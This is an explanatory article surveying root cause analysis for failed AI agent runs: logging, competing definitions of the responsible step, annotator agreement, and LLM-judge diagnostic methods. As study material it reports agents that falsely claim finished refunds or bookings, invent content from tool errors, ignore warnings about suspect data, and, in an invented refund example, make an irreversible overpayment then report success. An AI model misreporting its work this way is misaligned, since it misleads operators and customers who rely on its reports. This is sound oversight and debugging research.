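# Root cause analysis of AI agents' decisions: finding the responsible step or input and explaining it to operators

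## Agents, failed runs and the records they leave

Root cause analysis of AI agents' decisions means finding out which decision or input was responsible for an agent's failure at a task, and what somebody should change. The practice comes from engineering, where investigators trace a breakdown to its underlying cause so that they can remove the cause as well as repair the damage. Engineers disagree, though, about whether a serious failure ever has a single root cause. Teams that run large online services trace a fault through a map of which services depend on which. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) applies root cause analysis to AI agents, where the possible causes are an agent's individual actions instead of servers.

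The operator is the person who must act on the diagnosis. This may be a developer who wants to change the agent so that the failure does not recur, a supervisor who must decide whether to stop a live run, or an incident investigator who must establish afterwards what happened.

### Agents, runs and steps

An agent is a system that chooses actions in a sequence towards a goal. Most current agents consist of a language model and a surrounding program, the harness or scaffold. The model only produces text. When the text has the form of a request to some tool (a database query, a web search, a payment), the harness carries out the request and hands the result back to the model. That exchange is a tool call. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, write one turn of the loop like this:

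S → Y → A → O → S′

The state S consists of the goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The harness assembles a prompt from parts of S, never the whole, and the model generates a text Y from that prompt. The harness parses Y into an action A, the tool or environment returns an observation O, and the harness updates the state to S′. A diagnosis can depend on what the harness put in the prompt.

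A step is one turn of the loop, made up of an action and the observation that follows. A run is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task, which many papers call a "trajectory". These terms also apply to agents without a language model, such as a controller that learned to steer a robot by trial and reward, because they too choose actions in a sequence.

In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task and pass messages to one another. Magentic-One, which researchers often study, has an orchestrator that directs a fixed set of specialist agents. Captain-Agent assembles a new team for every task.

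The following case is invented. A shop owes a customer €20. Agent A handles refunds, and agent B reviews them.

1. A reads the customer's ticket.
2. A searches the shop's refund policies. An outdated policy comes first in the results.
3. A opens only the outdated policy.
4. A proposes a refund of €40.
5. B approves the proposal without checking it.
6. A issues the €40. Nobody can reverse the payment.
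7. A reports success.

### What a log keeps and what it loses

A log, or trace, is the stored record of a run. How much it contains depends on where in the system the developer records data. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a recorder between the agents and the language model to capture every request and response. For each step, their logs include the agent that acted, its complete input, the text it produced and, for a tool call, the tool's name, arguments, result and status. For the whole run, they also include the task, each agent's prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

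Other logs record far less. Who&When, an earlier collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs, includes the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of those runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. They also measured the effect of missing information on 220 failed runs of their own. They had a language model act as a judge, reading each log to find what went wrong, and then removed parts of the record. With the full record and the correct answer to the task, the judge named the right step in 30% of runs. Its accuracy was 19% without the agents' inputs and 17% with outputs alone. The paper presents the gain from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct as a relative gain, but the judge still failed to name the right step in about 70% of runs with the full record.

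In the refund case, an outputs-only log would show that A searched, opened a document and proposed €40. It would omit the list with the outdated policy at the top, so a reader could easily conclude that A had made up the figure.

Even a full record of messages omits the state of the order database, web pages and the clock during the run, and that state may have changed by the next morning. Hydari and Iqbal point out that anyone who wants to repeat a run has to freeze or replay these, and know the model version, the settings and the state of the random number generator, which is set by a starting number called the seed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving snapshots of the agent's memory and environment at each step, called checkpoints. Engineers can later restart the run from these.

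Logs are also poor at showing what depended on what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes how hard attribution is when a log records surface exchanges but not the flow of information beneath them. For example, a log can show that agent B received the ticket, the policy and agent A's proposal without showing which of them B based its approval on. Logs from different systems also come in different formats. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a diagnostic tool whose entire first stage converts these logs into a common form.

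### Why agents are harder to diagnose than ordinary programs

An ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a programmer can reproduce a fault. An agent may act differently each time. Its language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one by a random draw. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent's model gives a 64% chance to looking up the order, 20% to escalating the case, 14% to asking for clarification and 2% to denying the request, and a single draw determines which the agent does.

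A developer can remove the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, or can make the draws repeat by fixing the seed. Neither guarantees an identical run on a hosted service. The provider's servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests in a batch alters the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the totals differ in the last digits, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

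Randomness has a large effect on agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems, repeating every configuration ten times. At temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the problems in its worst round and 25.2% in its best, although nothing had changed between rounds. In one pair of runs, the task was to add a method to a piece of Django, a web framework. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Choosing "search" over "check" was not a mistake in itself, so it is hard to call it the root cause of the failure.

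This much random variation also makes it hard to tell whether a fix worked, because an agent that succeeds on a rerun might have succeeded without the change. One of the agents solved 53% of the problems at least once in five tries, but only 16% all five times. A stronger model solved 76% at least once and 49% all five times.

A wrong decision can also take many steps to show. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, after dozens of later decisions have built on it. Research collections mostly contain shorter runs. *ReCast* (2026) reports an average of 25 candidate steps, and a maximum of 59, across 175 failed runs. Even at that length, delay makes the responsible step harder to find, at least in some systems. When the responsible step fell in the first third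 of a Magentic-One run, the judge that Chen and colleagues tested found it 8% of the time, compared with 52% in the last third. In the other two systems they studied, accuracy stayed fairly level from beginning to end. They attribute the difference to Magentic-One's long cycles of exploring and re-planning, which delay the visible effects of a bad early plan.

A conventional program that breaks will often stop with an error message at or near the fault, but an agent can fail without one, as in the refund case, where every tool call succeeds. Wang and colleagues give a similar example of a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the existing appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every call returns a success code, and conventional log monitoring can find nothing wrong because the fault lies in the order of the calls.

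Sometimes the tool itself is at fault. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a database. Eleven returned a success code with the wrong data for at least one such request, typically because they ignored a misnamed filter and counted everything. The worst count was 691 times too large. The log of such a run contains no sign of the fault, because the wrong number is formatted just as a correct one would be. Dip and colleagues could expose the fault only by sending the API extra queries and comparing the answers.

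An agent can also report success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs in a simulated environment and found 616 in which the agent's last message claimed a finished action, such as a refund or a booking change, that the records did not support. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, a crude method, but human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. These false claims appeared in close to half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated user could verify the state independently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports a similar problem outside the laboratory, in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated tests, where the model turned error messages into fluent, plausible content for the user. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*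 (2026) explains that somebody downstream can still recover when an agent admits that data is unavailable, but won't know there is a failure to recover from when the agent invents the data.

### Detecting, attributing and repairing

"Finding out what went wrong" covers three tasks that need different evidence. Detection determines whether the run failed. Failure attribution identifies the agent, step or input responsible. Repair makes a change to rescue the current run or to keep later runs from failing in the same way. Advani notes that attribution methods generally start from a run already known to have failed, and the 616 false claims he reports show how large an assumption that is. If the €20 customer doesn't report the extra money, the shop may never learn that there was a failure to attribute.

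Detecting a fault does not necessarily lead the agent to correct it. In one experiment by Dip and colleagues, a judge that could see the results of the extra queries flagged 82% of the runs with a faulty tool. The agents received the warning but still reported the suspect number in 77% of the flagged runs. Wrong answers became rare only when the harness withheld the number, mostly because the agent then said it could not determine the count.

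Wang and colleagues tried to measure what each task contributes. They built 32 small workflows, including order processing, and ran each three times. They planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs by altering one decision, such as by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip a policy check. Every update to an order left a permanent record, so an agent that had tampered with an order could correct it but not erase the record of the tampering. A run passed only if the final state was right and the agent had done nothing unsafe along the way.

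| Help the agent received | Right final state | No unsafe action | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Repair after the run had failed | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The same, plus detection during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| The same, plus attribution to a step | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Late repair corrected nearly every final state but did not improve safety, because the harm had already happened. Most of the benefit came from detecting faults during the run, which interrupted the agent before they had spread. Adding attribution saved only two more runs, a gain that could be due to chance, although it shortened recovery by about a step. This small gain does not show that attribution is unimportant, because the experimenters had planted the faults themselves, and their software detected all 72 and located each one exactly. On naturally occurring failures,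 the judge in the study by Chen and colleagues found the right step less than a third of the time. The finding about timing applies better to natural failures. In the refund run, no diagnosis after step 6 can recover the money. A supervisor would have had to intervene earlier, and the developer can only protect later customers.

Even with all seven steps in view, it is far from obvious what the root cause is or what the developer should change. The customer would have received €20 if A had opened the current policy at step 3, or if B had checked the proposal at step 5. The money could not be recovered after step 6, but A was only carrying out a payment that B had approved. Before the run began, somebody had also left an outdated policy where a search would list it first.

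## What counts as the root cause of a failed run

The refund run has several plausible root causes, from A's choice of document at step 3 to the payment at step 6. Researchers who collect failed runs usually have to pick one, because they grade diagnostic methods against a human label. Their written rules for choosing that label differ and lead to different steps in this run.

### The earliest decisive error

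Most later work builds on a rule from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced the Who&When collection. Let τ stand for the run and Z(τ) for its outcome, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. A mistake is a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i acted wrongly at step t. To test a mistake, one imagines a second run, τ^(i,t), in which a correct action replaces the wrong one and everything before step t stays the same. If the second run succeeds, the mistake is a decisive error:

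Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

A run may contain several decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues collect them in a set C(τ) and treat the earliest as the principal cause:

C(τ) = {(i, t) : Δ(i,t) = 1}

(i\*, t\*) = arg min t, over all (i, t) in C(τ)

The "arg min" is the pair with the smallest t. Its step, t\*, is the decisive step, and its agent, i\*, is the responsible agent. The table below applies this definition to the refund run, and its last column is used in the next definition.

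| Step | Mistake? | Would correcting it rescue the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A reads the ticket | No | – | Yes |
| 2. A searches the policies | No | – | Yes |
| 3. A opens only the outdated policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. A proposes €40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. B approves without checking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. A issues €40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. A reports success | Yes | No | No |

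C(τ) contains four pairs, and the earliest is agent A at step 3.

Someone has to decide what happens in the imagined run after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues specify that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that both agents act perfectly from the correction onwards. The second run then succeeds whenever success was still possible just before the corrected step, which is true of every step up to and including the payment. Any mistake in that stretch is therefore a decisive error. The test excludes only mistakes that come after the run was already lost, such as the false report at step 7, and the word "earliest" does the rest of the work. In effect, the decisive step is the first mistake in the run. (If the run was lost before anyone made a mistake, perhaps because the task was impossible, it has no decisive step.)

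If A had mistyped its search at step 2, found nothing and immediately searched again correctly, the formula would make the typing error the decisive step, although it changed nothing. Zhang and colleagues can hardly have intended this, since they note that not every mistake leads to failure. But if everything after the corrected step goes well in the imagined second run, the formula cannot distinguish a harmless mistake from one that caused the failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a looser definition with no imagined second run: the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. This handles the typing error better, because the error contributed nothing, but it does not say how to establish that an action contributed.

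### The point of no return

Chen and colleagues labelled their 220 failed runs by a different rule. They look for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Write F(t) for the set of feasible continuations after step t, that is, all the ways in which the system could still carry on. The failure step is then

t\* = min {t : every continuation in F(t) ends in failure}

This is the point of no return, which in the refund run is step 6, the first "No" in the last column of the table. Before the payment goes out, A can still reopen the policies or ask B to look again.

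The point of no return depends on which continuations count as feasible. A language model's choices are partly random, so almost any continuation has some chance of occurring, and success usually becomes impossible only when something outside the model prevents it. For example, if the shop's software automatically paid every refund that B approved, the point of no return would move to step 5.

Chen and colleagues also have a rule about roles, which can conflict with their formula. When a later agent has the job of catching an error, they assign the failure to the step where that agent misses it. In their example, one agent invents a fact, a verifier overlooks it two steps later, and they label the verifier's step. B has this job in the refund run, so this rule gives step 5. The formula gives step 6, because A could have declined to pay. Two careful annotators following the paper could therefore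 label this run differently.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) marks a "critical failure step" in 170 failed runs, but this term is ambiguous in a similar way. The paper's introduction defines a critical failure as the "first unrecoverable failure" by any agent, while its annotation instructions define it as the earliest failure in the causal chain "from which the agent does not recover". The two definitions can differ when an agent could have recovered but didn't. A's critical failure is step 3 under the instructions, because A never recovered from opening the wrong policy, but step 6 under the introduction's definition, because recovery was still possible until the payment.

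### When the same agent carries on

An agent that has just failed is unlikely to behave perfectly after the correction. Some later papers keep the idea of a decisive error but drop the assumption of perfect behaviour. In *ReCast*, the system itself runs again from the corrected step, with the same weaknesses as before. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise lets the later steps unfold from the correction. It acknowledges that several steps may pass the test, and takes the earliest because the annotators of existing collections did so. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) actually carry out the second run. They restore the situation before the chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent finish on its own.

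If A opens the current policy at step 3 of the refund run, it will probably propose €20 and the run will succeed. If B instead rejects the proposal at step 5, A has to try again, and it may well open the same outdated policy and propose €40 a second time. If this happens in seven out of ten continuations, correcting step 5 rescues the run 30% of the time, which a 0-or-1 indicator cannot represent. The rate also depends on what the correction contains, since a rejection that mentions the current policy would probably work better than a bare "no".

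When an agent is fallible, the earliest correction that works may not be the most reliable. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, a back-office agent failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Making the agent look up a particular order at step 34 led to success in three of five continuations, while replacing the email at step 43 led to success in all five, at least with the better-worded replacements. A rule that selects the earliest successful correction would favour step 34. Canale and Soulis claim only to identify an effective intervention, which need not be the earliest cause.

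*DeFA* (2026) describes a method that also doesn't use "earliest" as a criterion. For each suspect step, a language-model judge considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the judge compares how directly each explains the failure and how good the evidence is. In the paper's example, steps 12, 16 and 19 form a chain, and the judge picks step 16. Directness is hard to define, though. In the refund run, step 3 directly explains why the amount was €40, while step 6 directly explains why the shop lost money.

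### Hard cases

Suppose that B approves a correct refund of €20, and A then reports success without paying. This is an omission, because the agent stops although the goal can still be reached. The shop could still pay the customer tomorrow. If the feasible continuations include work after the false report, some of them succeed and the run has no point of no return. If the run counts as over once the agent stops, the point of no return only marks where it stopped. The decisive-error rule handles this case better, because replacing the false report with the payment makes the run succeed. Omissions also occur in practice. In runs that were missing a single action at the end, the models that Canale and Soulis tested chose the final step for repair on their own 117 times, and 90% of these repairs succeeded.

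A different problem arises when several mistakes are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose A misread the customer's account number at step 1 and also opened the outdated policy at step 3. Correcting only the account number sends the right customer €40 instead of €20, while correcting only the policy sends €20 to a stranger. If nothing else in the run changes, neither correction prevents the failure, so C(τ) is empty and the run has no root cause. If everyone acts perfectly after the correction, step 1 becomes the decisive step and the diagnosis omits the outdated policy. If a developer then fixed only the account number error, A would use the outdated policy again for the next refund.

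Runs with several errors are common. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, and 68% of the runs had at least two. A marked failure was not necessarily enough to make the run fail, and many were repetitions. In one run with 22 marked failures, a browsing agent kept missing the information for a particular date, and the orchestrator kept proposing to send an email.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, use a formulation with room for all of this. The answer is a set of triples, one for each faulty agent:

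G(τ) = {(a₁, S₁, Y₁), …, (a_K, S_K, Y_K)}

Here a is a faulty agent, S is the set of its faulty steps and Y is the set of ways it failed. For the run with the misread account number, one triple would contain A with steps 1, 3, 4 and 6, and another would contain B with step 5. However, Jiang and colleagues build their predictor for two narrower tasks that are common in the field. One is to name a single responsible agent and step, and the other is to name the faulty agents and their kinds of failure without the steps.

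An action can also be reasonable at the time and still turn out badly, like the coding agent's choice of "search" over "check" in the Django task. Under a rule in the prompt printed in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the judge should prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but introduced the error anyway. In the refund run, which step that is depends on what A could see. If the search results showed dates, A had enough information, and step 3 remains the answer. If the outdated policy looked current, A did nothing wrong by opening it, and the first mistake would be B's approval, provided B could have found the newer policy. If B couldn't have found it, nobody in the run made a mistake, and the cause lies with whoever left the old policy in the search index.

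Finally, an agent may correct an error and then fail for another reason. Barke and colleagues describe a case from Who&When in which a browsing agent could not open some documents. The dataset's label places the root cause at this early failure, in step 3, but the orchestrator detected the problem and passed the job to an agent that specialises in files. Barke and colleagues instead label step 33, where the file agent tried to read a file that did not exist, as the point where the run became unrecoverable. Their objection to the older label is convincing, but it is less clear that step 33 was unrecoverable, because by their own account the agent had downloaded the document to a different location, and a later step might have opened it.

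### How far people agree

People usually label these runs by judgment rather than calculation. For Who&When, three experts on AI agents divided up the 184 failed runs. For each run, one expert named the agent mainly responsible, the step and the reason, and recorded whether the label was certain. All three then discussed the uncertain labels until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's work, and they relabelled runs where they found inconsistencies.

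Labeling took the three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or nearly half an hour per run in total. To decide whether a browsing agent had overlooked something, for example, an expert had to visit the websites and look for the information. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to pick the most severe one, and Zhang and colleagues concede that severity can be subjective. Their formula doesn't include severity, so the labels may not always follow the definition.

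Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own strategy and errors. Five involved poor coordination between agents. In one run, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven runs, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step. This is one team's judgement against another's on a small part of the collection, but a difference in definitions can't easily explain those seven labels.

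Other teams report better agreement. Chen and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before any discussion, their annotators reached 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They also say that the annotators divided the runs among themselves, so it is unclear how many runs were labelled independently by more than one person. Barke and colleagues report 0.89 on a comparable scale, Cohen's kappa, for 30 runs that three people each annotated. They present this mainly as evidence that their failure categories are well defined, so it is weaker evidence of agreement about the step.

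### Several valid answers or one place to start

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators disagree because the question can have more than one right answer, rather than because they make errors. To call a step a mistake, an analyst needs some idea of how the run should have gone, and a task often allows several good strategies. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so faults an agent that begins by writing code. Another analyst considers code a good start and places the failure elsewhere. Both can defend their answers. The paper therefore defines the result of attribution as a set of pairs, each made up of a step and a reason for blaming it, and several pairs can be valid at once.

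To see how much analysts differ, the team hired three people with at least five years' experience in AI to review the same 289 failed runs. Each marked every step they thought helped cause the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one person marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

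These numbers show that one person's list of faulty steps poorly predicts another's. They are weaker evidence that all the lists are valid, because the annotators never discussed their differences. A step that only one of them marked may reflect a different view of the task, a stricter standard or an oversight by the other two. The annotators also had a different job from the Who&When experts, and people who would agree on the main cause can still disagree about which minor errors to mark.

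Ma and colleagues offer evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the log. They found that several different interventions could each repair the same failed task, and they conclude that searching for a single responsible step is often "ill-posed". In the refund run, for example, correcting either step 3 or step 5 could have prevented the failure.

Many researchers still look for one step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) assumes that a single early decision introduces the fatal error, although it also describes labels for individual steps as costly and often ambiguous. *DCFA* (2026) defends the single answer on practical grounds, arguing that the decisive error is the most actionable point for repair, in contrast to approaches that list every error in a run. A developer with 22 marked failures in one run needs to know where to begin. The critics accept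 this too, and In and colleagues rank the steps in their own collection by how many annotators marked them, so that a developer can start with the steps that everyone considers faulty and still see the rest.

The practical defence supports naming one step first, but it does not show that this should be the earliest mistake. A developer could prevent this error at step 3 by deleting the old policy. Making B compare every proposal with the current policy would take more work, but it would also catch wrong amounts that don't come from old documents. For a supervisor watching the run live, the payment at step 6 is the most useful step to know about.

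## Finding the responsible step by reading the log

The most direct way to find the responsible step is to give a language model the log of the failed run and ask it which step caused the failure. This model, the judge, needs no access to the agent or its tools, and each reading costs between a few cents and a few dollars. Most of the methods below change how the judge reads the log or give it more information. Their scores should be interpreted cautiously because a rule that ignores the log sometimes scores as well.

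### Three ways to question a judge

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures on Who&When, mainly with GPT-4o as the judge. In the "all-at-once" procedure, the judge reads the entire log and names an agent and a step. In the "step-by-step" procedure, the judge sees the log grow one step at a time and checks whether each new step is a mistake, stopping at the first one it identifies. In "binary search", the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then sees only that half and decides again, until one step is left.

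Each procedure has a weakness. On the seven steps of the refund run, binary search takes about three decisions, but a wrong one can't be reversed. If the judge picks the second half because of the €40 payment, the policy search is excluded from the rest of the search. A judge going step by step has to assess step 3 before reading what followed from it. A judge that reads the whole log at once has all the evidence, but has to find one step in a long text.

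The table averages the results over four conditions: runs from Captain-Agent and from Magentic-One, each with and without the task's correct answer in the judge's prompt.

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's abstract reports 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the responsible step. Later papers often repeat the two figures together, but no single procedure achieved both. The judge named the agent most accurately when it saw the whole conversation, but did better on the step when it read in small portions. Even the better step results are close to guessing. On the Captain-Agent runs, when the judge did not know the correct answer to the task, all three procedures scored below the 19% that Zhang and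 colleagues calculate for a random guess.

In a combination of two of the procedures, the judge first named an agent from the full log and then went step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per run, compared with 17,000 for one all-at-once reading. Accuracy fell close to 0% for every procedure on the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The reasoning models of the time also missed most of the responsible steps. Going step by step through the Magentic-One runs, OpenAI's o1 found the responsible step in 13.8% of them, and DeepSeek R1 found it less often than GPT-4o did.

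Newer models do better than these with the same simple question. But the 2025 results shaped later work, in which researchers tried to reduce how much the judge had to compare distant parts of a log.

### Checking rules before judging

To notice that an agent misreported a number, a judge must compare the agent's message with a tool result that may be many steps earlier. AgentRx, the tool by Barke and colleagues, makes such comparisons before the judge starts. It converts the log to its common format, then uses a language model to write constraints, which are statements that should hold at particular steps. It writes some constraints once, based on the tools' specifications and, if there is one, the written policy that the agent must follow. It writes others at each step because they depend on what has happened so far in the run.

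A constraint has two parts. The guard specifies when the constraint applies, for example only after a call to a certain tool, and the assertion specifies what must then be true. When the guard is true, AgentRx checks the assertion, using a small program for structured data and a language model for unstructured data, and records any violation with the evidence. In the paper's example, a shopping assistant looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a constraint that counts the options in the tool's response, and the count doesn't match the number in the assistant's message.

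The judge then receives the task, the log, the list of violations and a checklist of yes/no questions about nine kinds of failure. It must name the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, though it may overrule the list. Barke and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on their 170 failed runs, repeating each test three times. The table shows how often the judge named exactly the labelled step.

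| Runs | Number | Median steps | Judge alone | With violations | With violations and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 35.6% |
| Sample from two earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 75% over prior work, which here means an adapted version of the Who&When procedure. Comparing the same GPT-5 judge with and without the violations shows more about the effect of the constraints. They added about 13 points on the retail runs and 10 on the mixed sample, but very little on the other two groups. On Flash, the best score, 82.5%, came from the checklist without any violations. Scores there are also high partly because the runs are short, since a blind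 guess among three steps is right a third of the time.

Written policies may explain part of this pattern. AgentRx can derive constraints from the retail agent's detailed policy, whereas Flash and Magentic-One have none. In the refund case, the €40 proposal would violate a constraint if the developer gave AgentRx the current refund policy. If AgentRx had only the run, it would derive its constraints from the outdated document that A opened, and €40 would look correct.

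A true violation can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned all its other steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it hadn't. The checks flagged step 51, where a content filter blocked a request, and the judge diagnosed that late consequence of the failure instead of the invented download. With GPT-5, the judge alone cost $0.05 per run, and the cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all its constraints at once, cost $0.18.

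### Tracing an error back to its source

As in the content-filter example, many steps that follow an early mistake look wrong only because they build on it. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model work out how the suspicious steps depend on one another.

The method has four stages. First, the model writes down what kind of answer the task needs, which agent should do what, and where mistakes are likely. At this stage it sees the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between. This is because later steps can be consistent with an early error, so a judge that reads the run first may accept the error too. The model then summarises the run in short windows at two levels of detail and uses these summaries to pick out suspect steps.

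In the second stage, the model labels how each later suspect relates to each earlier one. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, be unrelated to it, or introduce a new error. Another label marks a step whose output goes unused. FALAT discards suspects whose effects a later step corrected or that never reached the final answer. When a step merely builds on a faulty one, FALAT moves the blame back to the earlier step. In the refund run, A's payment builds on B's approval, the approval on A's proposal, and the proposal on the outdated policy, so the chain leads to step 3. However, the model could label B's missing check a new error, because checking is B's role, and that would make the result less certain.

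In the third stage, the model ranks the remaining candidate steps and examines the top three. It checks whether each step introduced the error or inherited it, and whether correcting the step would have made the run succeed. FALAT selects the earliest step that passes. This is close to the decisive-error rule, except that the model only predicts the effect of the correction, since FALAT never runs the agent again. Finally, the model compares the selected step with up to two steps on either side and lists reasons for and against each. This comparison is meant to keep the model from just justifying its first choice.

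The table shows the exact step accuracy that Rafi and colleagues report on Who&When. They ran FALAT and CHIEF themselves and took the other figures from the AgenTracer paper. CHIEF is an earlier method that reconstructs a causal graph of the run.

| Method | Captain-Agent (126 runs) | Magentic-One (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading the whole log | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| CHIEF with MiniMax 2.5 | 37.3% | 17.0% |
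| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| FALAT with GPT-5.4-Mini | 42.0% | 22.2% |
| FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |

FALAT beat CHIEF with each of the three models, but its lead over the other methods is less certain. No model gave the best result on both groups, and FALAT's lead on the 58 Magentic-One runs, 29.1% against AgenTracer's 20.7%, amounts to only about five runs. The dependency labels helped, but the summaries helped more. When Rafi and colleagues removed the labels, GPT-5.4-Mini's score on the Captain-Agent runs fell from 42.0% to 37.3%. Removing the summaries lowered it to 31.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from organising a long text so that the model can find the relevant parts. However, dividing the log into windows may cause the model to miss a link between steps that are far apart.

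### Reading the same log again

Both AgentRx and FALAT were tested mostly on logs short enough for a current model to read at once, but long tasks produce much larger logs. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that the judge's main problem with these larger logs is that it stops reading once it finds a plausible error.

Raj and colleagues propose a remedy called Continual Search. The judge has tools for opening parts of the record and gives a first diagnosis in the normal way. They then prompt it three more times to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it has not yet examined. As a control, they start from the same first diagnosis and only ask the judge to reconsider it. The next table compares the first diagnosis with the last one. Each collection has its own scoring method, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In MegaRCA-Mix,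 which the team compiled from 50 failed runs, the judge has to name the kind of failure rather than the step.

| Collection | Median log, in tokens | GPT-5.5, first → last | Opus 4.8, first → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.356 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.608 |
| TRAIL | 100,000 | 0.429 → 0.494 | 0.482 → 0.543 |
| TELBench | 39,000 | 0.182 → 0.242 | 0.091 → 0.152 |
| AgentRx, retail runs | 7,200 | 0.310 → 0.241 | 0.414 → 0.379 |
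| Who&When, Captain-Agent runs | 2,400 | 0.516 → 0.437 | 0.373 → 0.349 |

More searching helped on long logs but hurt on short ones. On a short log, the judge has already read everything, so the extra prompts only pressure it to change its answer, often for the worse. On long logs, the gains coincided with new reading. On TRAIL, Opus 4.8 went from having read 20,000 tokens of distinct material to 24,000 under Continual Search, but only to 21,000 in the control.

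On MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 gained just as much from the control prompt, which simply asked it to reconsider, and this complicates the explanation. Opus 4.8 gained almost nothing from that prompt. TELBench has only 33 runs, and each improvement there amounts to two more correct answers. In the longest third of the MegaRCA-Mix and TELBench logs, Opus 4.8 did no better after the extra prompts than before.

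Raj and colleagues also tested whether several independent readings would do as well. They had Opus 4.8 diagnose each TRAIL run four times and took a majority vote. The vote scored 0.430, worse than a single reading, and cost $6.52 per run, compared with $1.59 for a single reading and $3.43 for Continual Search. Voting can't help if the model overlooks the same part of the log in all four readings.

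Even so, finding the right location remains difficult. TRAIL also has a stricter score that requires both the right location and category. On this score, GPT-5.5 improved from 0.143 to 0.207 and Opus 4.8 from 0.133 to 0.152.

### Training a model and comparing with successful runs

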